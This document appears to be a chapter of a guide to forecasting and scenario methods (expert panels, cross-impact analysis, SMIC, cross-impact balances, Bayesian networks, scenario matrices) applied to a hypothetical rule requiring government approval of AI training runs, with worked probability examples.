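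An analyst can also misread the answers to a well-worded question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One question asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that progress had been "rapid". According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported the average expert's answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected this after criticism. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it.

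LEAP has also asked about something close to the approval rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

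The worked example's probability of 0.20 for the approval rule looks high beside the 25% in this forecast, because blocking a single release should be easier than putting a permanent system of pre-training approvals into force. The comparison is imperfect because the approval rule could also come from China and the LEAP experts answered before the July attack and the November election.

### Checking panels against outcomes

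The Persuasion Tournament's participants underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
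| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Some forecasts were too optimistic. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did no better than simply extending the current trend.

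Newer forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

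In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Most of that growth had already happened before the survey closed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May.

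Forecasts about society have missed in both directions. The Metaculus workshop gave a 15% chance to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters overestimated how prominent AI would be to the public in 2025, although they were about right on benchmarks. The approval rule depends heavily on public attention, so the panel shouldn't simply raise all its probabilities to correct for past caution about AI.

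AI systems can now make forecasts too. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting world events, in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. A ministry could add such systems to its panel cheaply. It should be careful when using them for the third and fourth questions, because AI was markedly worse at conditional forecasts in a test in about late 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten.

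### When expertise helps

People learn to forecast by seeing many similar cases and finding out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain today can check tomorrow and try again. Nobody has had this kind of practice with approval rules for AI. Convergence Analysis similarly points out that forecasters usually start from the rate at which similar events have happened, and that catastrophic risk from AI has no similar past events to count.

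The panel has more relevant experience for some questions than for others. Insurers have records of large losses from software failures and cyberattacks, which help with the accident question. Legislative staff have seen many bills fail and know how long the successful ones take. But no government has had to respond to a billion-dollar AI accident, so experts have the least evidence for the third question, where they gave the rule an even chance. They can draw on accidents in aviation or nuclear power, provided they explain why AI would be similar.

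Events further in the future are also harder to judge. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. In early December 2026, the deadline for the approval rule was more than 750 days away.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that starting from past rates and adjusting slightly, which usually works best, may do worse in AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. Some forecasters reply that AI's capabilities tend to advance together, so the many wrong forecasts since 2022 may amount to one large mistake. In the Persuasion Tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on questions about AI progress, which gives some support for using specialists on such questions. For the approval rule, the analyst should therefore recruit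 engineers, legislative staff and superforecasters, and record which group gave which answer.

### One average or several camps

Suppose half the panel doubts that governments will ever slow a strategic technology, and the other half believes they will act once they are frightened. The two groups might answer as follows.

| Question | Doubters | Believers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
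| Rule after an accident | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Rule without an accident | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Rule overall | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The averages match the worked example exactly, yet nobody on this panel gives the rule an even chance after an accident.

The evidence for averaging forecasts is good. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, because people's errors partly cancelled out. A ministry that has to decide how many inspectors to train also needs a single probability. Dividing the panel into camps can exaggerate how sure each side is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

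Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, such as the tendency to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. A larger panel does not always help either. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than the ten best did. When a panel is deeply divided, the result also depends on the type of average. The two final medians in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues were 20% and 0.12%. Their simple mean is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%.

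The case for keeping the camps separate is stronger when writing scenarios. The doubters can explain how an accident leads to hearings and voluntary promises, and the believers can explain how it leads to a law, but no expert has a story for the average. Separate camps also let the analyst learn from what happens. If a serious accident occurred and no rule followed by the deadline, that would favor the doubters' view, because they gave this result about six times the probability that the believers did.

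Kilian and colleagues used this approach on a larger scale, according to Convergence Analysis. They surveyed experts on 14 features of future AI, which could combine in more than 15 million ways, and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that such scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. A camp may be large only because the analyst invited more of its members, and events may take a course that no camp expected, such as an approval rule that comes out of a deal between the US and China.

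The analyst can run the next calculations with the averages, then repeat them with each camp's figures. If the ministry would make the same decision in all three cases, it does not need to settle the disagreement first.

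## Calculating how events change one another's probability

The panel has judged how one event, a serious accident, would change the chance of the approval rule. But a scenario usually contains several events, and some may make the rule more likely while others make it less likely. For example, an accident could frighten legislators in the same year that Chinese developers catch up with American ones, and the panel has not judged how likely the rule would be in that case. Cross-impact analysis estimates probabilities for such combinations from judgements about pairs of events.

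### From a card game to a computer program

The cross-impact method began with a game called *Future*, which Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. The company gave away thousands of copies to promote its 100th anniversary, as Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method*. Each card described a future event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how to change the probabilities of other events. At the end, the events that had happened made up a scenario. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, and sometimes did best by investing in a different event that made it more likely.

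In 1968 Gordon and Hayward programmed the game at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer played it many times and counted how often each event happened. Later users included the CIA, which studied the future of Rhodesia, and the Paris Airport Authority, which wanted to know what might affect its air traffic up to 1990.

### The event list and the first answers

The analyst starts by listing events, usually between 10 and 40. Including an irrelevant event only adds work, but the result cannot reflect any event left off the list.

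Experts then estimate each event's initial probability. Gordon describes two ways to do this. Experts can judge each event as if none of the others had happened, and the later calculation then adds the influences between events. Or they can allow for the chance that the other events will happen, and the calculation then mainly tests whether their estimates are consistent. The analyst has to tell the panel which method to use, because an expert who expects a rule only after a disaster would give the rule almost no chance under the first method and perhaps a substantial chance under the second.

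The example below uses the second instruction and only three events. The numbers are illustrative and come from an imagined second panel, which is more hopeful about the rule than the first and uses a looser definition of a disaster:

- **R, the approval rule**, has a probability of 0.30.
- **A, a disaster** in which an AI system causes at least $100 million of damage by the end of 2027, has a probability of 0.40.
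- **B, a near tie**, means that by the end of 2027 the best models from the two leading countries are less than three months apart. It has a probability of 0.50.

The panel also estimates how probable one event becomes if another happens, which is the step that gives the method its name. It puts the probability of the rule at 0.50 after a disaster and 0.20 in a near tie. The panel thus assumes that a disaster would make the rule more likely, though Tan's model gives some reason to doubt this.

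### Which answers are possible

Once an expert has given initial probabilities for two events, some conditional probabilities are impossible. Suppose the rule comes into force in 30 of 100 possible futures and a disaster happens in 40. If a disaster raised the rule's probability to 0.90, both would happen in 36 futures, but the rule comes into force in only 30. The highest possible probability of the rule given a disaster is therefore 30/40, or 0.75.

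There can also be a lowest possible answer. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.50 and another 0.60. The two add up to more than 1, so they must happen together in at least 10 of 100 futures. The first event therefore has a probability of at least 10/60, or 0.17, if the second one happens. In general:

(P(R) − 1 + P(A)) / P(A) ≤ P(R | A) ≤ P(R) / P(A)

The analyst replaces a negative lower limit with 0 and an upper limit above 1 with 1. For the disaster, the formula gives a lower limit of −0.75, so the permitted range is 0 to 0.75. For the near tie, the range is 0 to 0.60. The panel's answers, 0.50 for the disaster and 0.20 for the near tie, fall within these ranges.

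When an answer falls outside the limits, the analyst should ask the expert which estimate to revise rather than move the answer to the nearest limit. The expert may have set the initial probability too low or exaggerated the effect of the disaster, and only the expert can decide which. Gordon considers finding such inconsistencies one of the main benefits of the exercise.

### From probabilities to odds ratios

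The panel has not said how likely the rule is without a disaster or without a near tie, but both figures follow from its other answers, as they did for the first panel:

P(R | not A) = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.167

P(R | not B) = (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40

The analyst converts each probability into odds and divides those odds by the rule's initial odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. This gives an odds ratio for each event's occurrence or non-occurrence.

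| What the analyst learns | Probability of the rule | Odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster happens | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| No disaster happens | 0.167 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| There is a near tie | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| There is no near tie | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.56 |

An event's non-occurrence needs its own odds ratio because it can also change the probability of other events. If 2027 ends without a disaster, the main reason some experts gave for expecting a rule has disappeared, so the rule's probability should fall below 0.30.

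### The rule in four cases

To combine the events, the analyst multiplies the initial odds by one ratio for the disaster and one for the near tie. After a disaster without a near tie, the odds are 0.43 × 2.33 × 1.56, or about 1.56, which is a probability of 0.61. The table gives all four cases. The analyst calculates the chance of each case by assuming that A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely.

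| Case | Chance of the case | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, no near tie | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Disaster and near tie | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Near tie, no disaster | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With a near tie, a disaster would therefore raise the rule's probability less than half as much as it would without one, to slightly above the initial 0.30.

The average over the four cases, weighted by their chances, is 0.298, slightly below the panel's estimate of 0.30. They differ because the analyst multiplies odds but averages probabilities. After a disaster, the starting probability is 0.50. Multiplying its odds by 1.56 raises the probability by 0.109, while multiplying them by 0.58 lowers it by 0.132. The two cases are equally likely, so their average is 0.489 instead of the panel's 0.50. Without a disaster, the error is smaller and in the other direction, and the two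 errors mostly cancel.

A gap of 0.002 in the total is harmless, but the figures behind it differ by more, and those differences grow if the events are related. Suppose a near tie makes developers hurry, so that a disaster has a probability of 0.50 with a near tie and 0.30 without one. The panel's 0.50 for the rule after a disaster would then already reflect that many disasters happen during near ties. Multiplying by the near-tie ratio counts part of that effect again, and the four cases now give the rule an average probability of only 0.46 after a disaster.

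### Changing one answer

One reason analysts change inputs is to test how much a doubtful answer affects the results. In such a sensitivity test, the panel might lower the probability of the rule after a disaster from 0.50 to 0.40 and leave its other answers alone.

| Case | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, no near tie | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Disaster and near tie | 0.37 | 0.28 |
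| Neither | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Near tie, no disaster | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.298 | 0.299 |

The average hardly moves, because the panel still gives the rule 0.30 overall. If fewer rules follow disasters, more must pass without one. A ministry that only wanted the overall probability could ignore the disputed answer, but a scenario writer now needs a better explanation of how a rule might pass without a disaster.

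In a policy test, the analyst changes an event's probability and keeps the odds ratios fixed. Suppose a safety programme halves the chance of a disaster, from 0.40 to 0.20. The rule's probability in each of the four cases stays the same, but the cases without a disaster become more likely, so the rule's average probability falls from 0.298 to 0.234. Preventing disasters would thus make the rule less likely. The rule is also meant to prevent disasters, so its supporters would need to find other arguments for it.

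The policy test is valid only if the disaster causes the change in the rule's probability. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give the example of a heat alarm and a smoke alarm in the same building. When one goes off, the other is more likely to go off, but disconnecting the first would not silence the second. If fast progress in AI made both disasters and rules more likely, as in the earlier example, a programme that prevented disasters without slowing progress would lower the chance of a rule by less than calculated.

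### Playing the matrix many times

An analyst can work out the eight possible combinations of three events by hand, but twenty events have more than a million (2²⁰), so analysts use simulation. In Gordon's procedure, the computer picks an event at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the event's probability, the event happens. The computer then multiplies the odds of the remaining events by the matching ratios and repeats these steps with another event until none remain.

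Suppose the computer picks the disaster first and draws 0.27. This is below 0.40, so the disaster happens and the odds of the rule rise from 0.43 to 1. For the near tie it draws 0.81, which is above 0.50, so there is no near tie and the odds of the rule rise to 1.56, a probability of 0.61. For the rule it draws 0.55, which is below 0.61, so the rule comes into force. This play gives one bare scenario, with a disaster, a clear leader and an approval rule. If the computer played 10,000 times and always decided the rule last, the rule would come into force in about 2,980 plays.

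Simulation estimates the frequency of single events well but that of rare combinations poorly. A scenario with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about once in 10,000 runs, or not at all. This matters for AI because some of the worst outcomes may be rare combinations of events. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, warns that the simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect catastrophes.

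### Too many questions

Each of n events can affect all the others, so a full matrix needs n² − n conditional judgements. That is 6 for three events, 90 for ten, 380 for twenty and 1,560 for forty. At one minute each, 380 judgements would take an expert more than six hours, and Gordon says the chances of falling asleep before finishing the larger matrices are high.

The analyst can leave out pairs of events that cannot affect each other. In *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, Turoff and Bañuls (2011) divide events into sources, which no other event on the list can change; outcomes, which change no other event; and dynamic events, which can both change other events and be changed by them. Their example, on software projects, has 4 sources, 10 dynamic events and 4 outcomes, and needs about 196 estimates, compared with 306 conditional judgements for a full matrix of 18 events. For the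 approval rule, the Democrats' victory in November 2026 would be a source because it has already happened, and the analyst could treat the rule as an outcome.

Gordon says that conditional judgements have not been proved more accurate than direct ones. If they were more accurate, the effort would be easier to justify. Roponen and Salo cite some evidence that people judge relative sizes better than absolute numbers, which is a reason to ask how many times more likely the rule would become. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies of it.

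### What pairs leave out

Judgements about pairs of events do not determine the probabilities when three events interact. The panel's answers, together with the independence of A and B, are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.50 for the rule after both a disaster and a near tie. At 0, a disaster never leads to the rule if there is a near tie, and always does if there is not. At 0.50, a near tie makes no difference once a disaster has happened. Multiplying the odds ratios gives 0.37 if we assume that a near tie changes the odds of the rule by the same factor whether or not there has been a disaster. That assumption may be wrong, because legislators who usually worry about foreign competition might briefly disregard it after an AI system blacks out a city.

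If experts disagree about the direction of an effect, averaging their estimates can hide the effect. Half the panel might think that in a near tie neither government would dare to slow its developers, and put the rule's probability at 0.05. The other half might think that both governments would accept limits, since neither could expect to win, and put it at 0.55. The average is 0.30, the same as the initial probability, so the odds ratio is 1. The matrix would then show that the near tie has no effect on the rule, although both groups expect a large one. The analyst can run a separate matrix for each group, or split the near tie into two events, one in which the countries can verify each other's training runs and one in which they can't. Some of the disagreement may come from experts having different versions of the near tie in mind.

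### Order

The limits constrain each answer using two initial probabilities, but they do not ensure that the answers for the two directions of a pair agree. In a sample matrix that Gordon uses to explain odds ratios, event 1 has a probability of 0.25 and event 2 has 0.40. If event 1 happens, event 2 rises to 0.50, and if event 2 happens, event 1 rises to 0.60. Every answer is within its limits, but the probability that both events happen is 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125, if the computer processes event 1 first, and 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24, if it processes event 2 first. With only these two events, each would still happen as often as the experts said, so checking the totals would not reveal the contradiction.

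The order in which events are processed also affects policy tests. In a made-up example about the chemical industry, Gordon gave declining returns on conventional research a probability of 0.20, rising to 0.40 if governments intervene more in innovation. When he made the intervention certain and ran the matrix again, the probability rose only to 0.29. This is probably because the computer picked the events in random order. In about half the plays, it would process the research returns before the intervention and still use 0.20. The average of 0.20 and 0.40 is 0.30, and the other results of that test fit the same pattern.

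For the approval rule, the same test, with the disaster treated as certain and no near tie in the model, would give a probability of about 0.40, although the panel said 0.50. The analyst can avoid this discrepancy by deciding the fixed event first and then the others in order of their deadlines. This order does not fully represent time, because a rule might come into force in early 2027 and a disaster follow in the autumn. The panel's 0.50 includes such futures. To learn how legislators would react to a disaster, the ministry should ask about a rule that comes into force afterwards.

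### Missing events and false precision

Turoff and Bañuls try to account for events that are not on the list. They use the logarithm of the odds, which lets them add influences instead of multiplying them. On this scale, a probability of 0.50 is 0, higher probabilities are positive, and lower ones are negative. The approval rule starts at −0.85. A disaster adds 0.85 and the absence of a near tie adds 0.44, which gives a total of 0.44, or a probability of 0.61.

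Each event in the model also has a constant that stands for everything not listed. In the software example, these constants make up 9% of the total influence. Turoff made all the estimates himself, and the constants come from the same estimates, so they can capture influences he had vaguely in mind but not ones he had never considered. The low figure therefore doesn't rule out an important omission. Similarly, if a panel had never considered a break-in by an AI agent, its constants would not reflect that possibility.

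Calculated results also look more exact than the answers behind them. Suppose each of the panel's two conditional answers could be wrong by 0.10 in either direction. The probability of the rule after a disaster without a near tie could then be anything from 0.40 to 0.78, so reporting 0.61 to two decimal places would be misleading. A single figure can also hide disagreement between experts. On the divided panel described earlier, the average answers imply that an accident multiplies the odds of the rule by 4, but the doubters' own answers imply a factor of 3.1 and the believers' a factor of 11.4.

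### SMIC: making the answers fit

Several later methods repair some of these faults. SMIC, a French method from 1974, is based on combinations of events. The analyst asks for each event's initial probability and its probability if each other event does or does not happen. For six events, this means 6 initial and 60 conditional answers. The method corrects the answers so that they obey the laws of probability, then calculates a probability for each of the 64 possible combinations. Gordon credits SMIC to Duperrin and Gabus, but a 1975 French report names Duperrin and Michel Godet.

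That report, Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux (1975), *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000*, describes a study for the French atomic energy commission and the state electricity company. A working group, helped by about twenty engineers, listed 65 variables that might affect nuclear power in Europe, from the price of fossil fuels to a nearby reactor accident. The group recorded which variables influenced which others and used a program to find the most important, including variables that acted through long chains. The next stages were to survey experts about a short list of events, correct their answers, rank the resulting scenarios by probability and test how sensitive the ranking was.

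SMIC gives a single probability for each combination, so the order in which a computer decides the events no longer matters. But when an expert gives two contradictory answers, SMIC cannot determine which one the expert would have withdrawn, so its correction may replace a considered judgement with a number nobody believes. According to The Millennium Project's *Structural Analysis*, users choose their exploratory scenarios from among the most probable combinations. In the approval-rule example, neither of the two most probable combinations includes a disaster or a rule.

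### Cross-impact balances: dropping the probabilities

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balances in Stuttgart. The references in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) trace the method to his 2001 report on a liberalised electricity market. The analyst describes a system as a set of factors, each with two or more possible states, and scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders the states of other factors. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains that the scores can come from published research as well as experts.

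To check a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each factor's possible states receive from the other factors in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state. Suppose "rule in force" scores +2 with a disaster and −2 without one, and −1 with a near tie and +1 without one. "No rule" receives the opposite scores. If a disaster happens during a near tie, "rule in force" totals +1 and "no rule" totals −1, so only the scenario with the rule is consistent.

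These scores roughly follow the panel's odds ratios, but the rule's probability in that case, based on the panel's answers, was only 0.37. The method leaves out the panel's initial judgment that such rules are unlikely. It also excludes a rule in a near tie without a disaster, although the earlier calculation gave that outcome a 10% chance. Consistency is therefore not a measure of probability, and Roponen and Salo add that a method without probabilities cannot supply the numbers for a conventional risk analysis.

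Cross-impact balances can handle feedback. The analyst can start from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly move factors to their highest-scoring states until the system settles on one consistent scenario or repeats a small cycle of scenarios. For example, a disaster might create support for strict rules, the rules might prevent further disasters, and years of calm might weaken support until governments relax the rules and another disaster follows. A single table of probabilities for the end of 2028 would not show that cycle. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, at the University of Stuttgart, maintains ScenarioWizard, the software for these calculations.

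### Bayesian networks: asking about combinations

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events with arrows from each event to those that depend directly on it. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. If arrows lead from the disaster and the near tie to the approval rule, the rule's table has the four rows calculated above. The analyst can ask the panel for these four probabilities directly to find out whether the disaster and the near tie interact. Each further arrow doubles the table's length, so this only works if few events point to the rule. The arrows cannot form a loop, so representing events that influence each other requires separate copies of them for successive periods.

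Roponen and Salo show how to build such a network from pairs of events. They ask how many times more likely one event becomes if another happens. A disaster raises the probability of the rule from 0.30 to 0.50, a factor of 1.67. The same factor applies in the other direction, so if the rule comes into force, the probability of a disaster is 0.40 × 1.67, or 0.67. This symmetry halves the number of judgements and rules out contradictions like the one in Gordon's matrix, but other contradictions can remain. In their example of a fictional island's electricity supply, the multipliers look reasonable, but the probabilities for combinations of nuclear and renewable power add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

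Their program therefore searches for scenario probabilities that add up to 1 and match the answers as closely as possible. Unlike a simulation, it always gives the same result for the same answers. Such a search can find four probabilities for the approval rule that fit all the panel's answers exactly. If the near tie must still change the odds by the same factor with and without a disaster, these are 0.64, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.09, in the order of the earlier table, so the shortcut of multiplying odds ratios was off by at most about 0.03.

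The search can't add knowledge that the panel didn't provide. Eleven factors with three outcomes each form 177,147 scenarios, but at most 495 multipliers describe the relations between the factors, so many sets of probabilities fit equally well. The program chooses one fairly close to treating all scenarios as equally likely. Factors it processes early have more influence, so Roponen and Salo recommend starting with factors that later ones don't affect. They tested the method in a study of 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces, where it helped people explore alternative futures, which supports its usefulness for discussion but not the accuracy of its probabilities.

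### Uses on AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* encourages AI developers to use cross-impact analysis before important decisions, such as whether to release a new model. The events they analyze might include a rival's release, a new round of investment or the founding of another company. The paper recommends asking for probabilities instead of scores, starting with a company's own experts and bringing in outsiders if the results prove useful.

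It also cites the survey by Kilian and colleagues, described earlier, as an application to AI. However, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used a different technique. Experts rated the likelihood and impact of 47 possible conditions one at a time. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and removed pairs whose conditions contradicted each other. An average of two likelihoods does not show how one condition affects the other, since two conditions that are each 50% likely get the same average whether they always occur together or never do. The study is useful for sorting possible futures, but it does not show how well experts can judge cross-impacts in AI.

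*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that AI risk scenarios have become more sophisticated, but methods for assigning them probabilities or comparing their importance are still limited. Most existing work represents uncertainty by describing several possible scenarios. The nuclear industry instead uses event trees, which start from a failure such as a loss of coolant and assign a probability to each later branch. Nuclear engineers can base these probabilities on a reactor's design and records of failed pumps, but AI policy analysts lack comparable information.

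AI may reduce the work of filling in the matrix. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines simulated experts with cross-impact balances. It also randomly varies the scores to see which scenarios remain, a sensible test for any matrix based on opinion. A simulated panel can answer 380 questions without tiring and answer them again after every major incident. But its members may make the same errors, and AI did markedly worse than people at conditional forecasts in the late-2025 test mentioned earlier.

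For the approval rule, a small matrix that the panel updates often is probably more useful than a large one. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* notes that a full analysis can take several months, and by then a new model or an election may have changed many of the answers. A matrix of six events needs only 30 conditional judgements. The analyst can use the time saved to ask the panel directly about the few combinations of events that matter most, starting with a disaster during a near tie.

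## Choosing a few scenarios from opposed uncertainties

Nobody can write or compare scenarios for every possible combination of events, so the analyst has to choose a few that could happen and would lead the ministry to different decisions.

*Deepening Futures with System Structure* (2016) discusses how many scenarios to keep. Shell held for many years that more than two confuse people, though in 2005 it tried three, based on a "trilemma" (three conflicting aims that nobody can fully achieve together). Four is popular because crossing two axes gives a set that is easy to remember. Eight or sixteen are too many to be useful in discussions with executives, while two may oversimplify.

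### The two-axis matrix

Most sets of four scenarios come from a matrix that Pierre Wack created at Shell in the 1970s and Peter Schwartz popularised in a 1991 book. Bishop and colleagues report that consultants now use the matrix by default for all their scenario work. In the guide that Nova excerpts, planners start from a decision, list the driving forces, set aside those already determined, and reduce the remaining uncertainties to two axes. For the approval rule, Trump's term is close to determined, so he is president in all four scenarios. It is still uncertain whether there will be a disaster and whether there will be a near tie.

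Workshop groups usually rank uncertainties by discussion or vote. A group that has already estimated probabilities can calculate a score for each event instead:

score = p × (1 − p) × (change in the rule's probability)²

Here p is the event's own probability. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 0.50, so it measures how uncertain the event is, and the squared term measures its importance. A disaster raises the rule's probability from 0.167 to 0.50, so it scores 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.333², or 0.027. The near tie scores 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.20², or 0.010. Suppose a US–China treaty on AI has a 2% chance and would raise the rule's probability by 0.60. It scores only 0.007, so a group that followed the ranking would drop it. Some of the most important events in AI may be just as unlikely, so the analyst should keep a separate list of such events and check the finished scenarios against it.

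An event's score is the amount of variance in the outcome that it accounts for. The rule's total variance is 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, and the two events together account for less than a fifth of it. The rule could therefore pass or fail in any of the four corners.

The analyst then names the two poles of each axis in words that people can check, such as "at least $100 million of damage by the end of 2027", and checks that all four corners can occur. If the axes were the pace of AI progress and the length of the tasks AI can complete, two corners could hardly occur, because the two quantities rise together. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) passes this check because it crosses AI advancement with the development of workers' skills, and workers could be either ready or unprepared for rapid AI progress.

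### Four scenarios for the approval rule

The disaster and the near tie give the following four scenarios. "Clear leader" means the best models from the two leading countries are at least three months apart.

| Scenario | Situation at the end of 2027 | How the rule could pass | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Disaster, clear leader | Frightened legislators act, and the leader's developers can afford a delay | Developers offer voluntary audits instead |
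| Too Close to Stop | Disaster, near tie | The two leading countries adopt matching rules | Neither can check whether the other has stopped |
| Quiet Lead | No disaster, clear leader | The EU adds approvals to an existing law | Few voters demand it |
| Photo Finish | No disaster, near tie | Governments want control over training to prevent theft of models | Each month of inspection could cost a country the lead |

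On the panel's figures, the rule is most likely in Brakes and least likely in Photo Finish.

The matrix works as long as every corner is possible, even if one event makes the other more likely. But the analyst has to know about any such link before giving the corners probabilities, and these two events are probably linked. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that an arms race could lead developers to take shortcuts on safety. A disaster could also make the leading country pause while its rival catches up. Theft of a model could cause both events, by letting a rival catch up and by giving a dangerous system to people who are less careful with it.

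Suppose, as before, that a disaster has a probability of 0.50 with a near tie and 0.30 without one. The probability of Too Close to Stop then rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and that of Brakes falls from 0.20 to 0.15. All four scenarios are still worth writing. But a ministry that assumed independence would prepare too much for a disaster that governments can easily respond to, and too little for one in which rivalry hinders their response.

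### Axes built from tensions

In a tension-based set, both poles of an axis are aims that somebody pursues, and each gain in one brings some loss in the other. A disaster is not one side of a tension, because hardly anyone is trying to cause one. The World Economic Forum's axes do not form a tension either, since progress in AI does not prevent anyone from training workers.

Two tensions are important for how the approval rule would work. One is between speed and assurance, because thorough tests delay training. The other is between openness and control. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets anyone run and alter it. Users then depend less on a few large companies, but nobody can take the model back from criminals. Crossing the two tensions gives four versions of the rule in force:

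| | Openness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | The authority approves runs within a week, and developers may publish the weights | Approval is quick, but only a few licensed companies may hold the models |
| **Assurance** | Tests take months, but anyone may use a model that passes | Tests take months, and approved models stay in guarded data centres |

This matrix helps a ministry design the rule, while the earlier one helps it consider whether the rule will pass. The two matrices are connected because a near tie strengthens the case for speed and a disaster strengthens the case for assurance. The conflict between speed and assurance is therefore strongest in Too Close to Stop.

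A single line from speed to assurance also leaves out cases where the two rise or fall together. A slow authority with poor tests would achieve neither, and better automated tests might improve both. If such outcomes are plausible, the analyst should give speed and assurance separate axes. Otherwise the ministry may assume the conflict is fixed and overlook a policy that would ease it, such as paying for faster tests.

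### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis handles more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists several parameters, gives each a few possible values, and removes combinations that contradict themselves. For the approval rule, the list might be:

| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Worst AI accident | Minor, costly, deadly |
| International race | US ahead, near tie, China ahead |
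| Pace of AI progress | Slowing, steady, accelerating |
| Checks on foreign training runs | None, partial, reliable |
| Approval rules | None, in one jurisdiction, in both the US and China |

Five parameters with three values each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations. The analyst checks values in pairs instead of reading every combination. There are ten pairs of parameters, and each has 3 × 3 pairs of values, so 90 judgements are enough. Rejecting one pair of values removes all 27 combinations that contain it.

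A combination survives only if all ten of its pairs do, so rejecting a few pairs can eliminate many combinations. If the analyst rejects 18 of the 90 pairs, scattered at random, only about 23 of the 243 combinations remain on average. A careless rejection can therefore discard many plausible combinations. For example, an analyst might reject the pairing of approval rules in both the US and China with no checks on foreign training runs, reasoning that neither government could trust the other. Yet each might adopt a rule because it feared accidents at home. The analyst should write down a reason for every rejection and keep pairs that are merely unlikely. Checking pairs can also miss contradictions that appear only when three values are combined.

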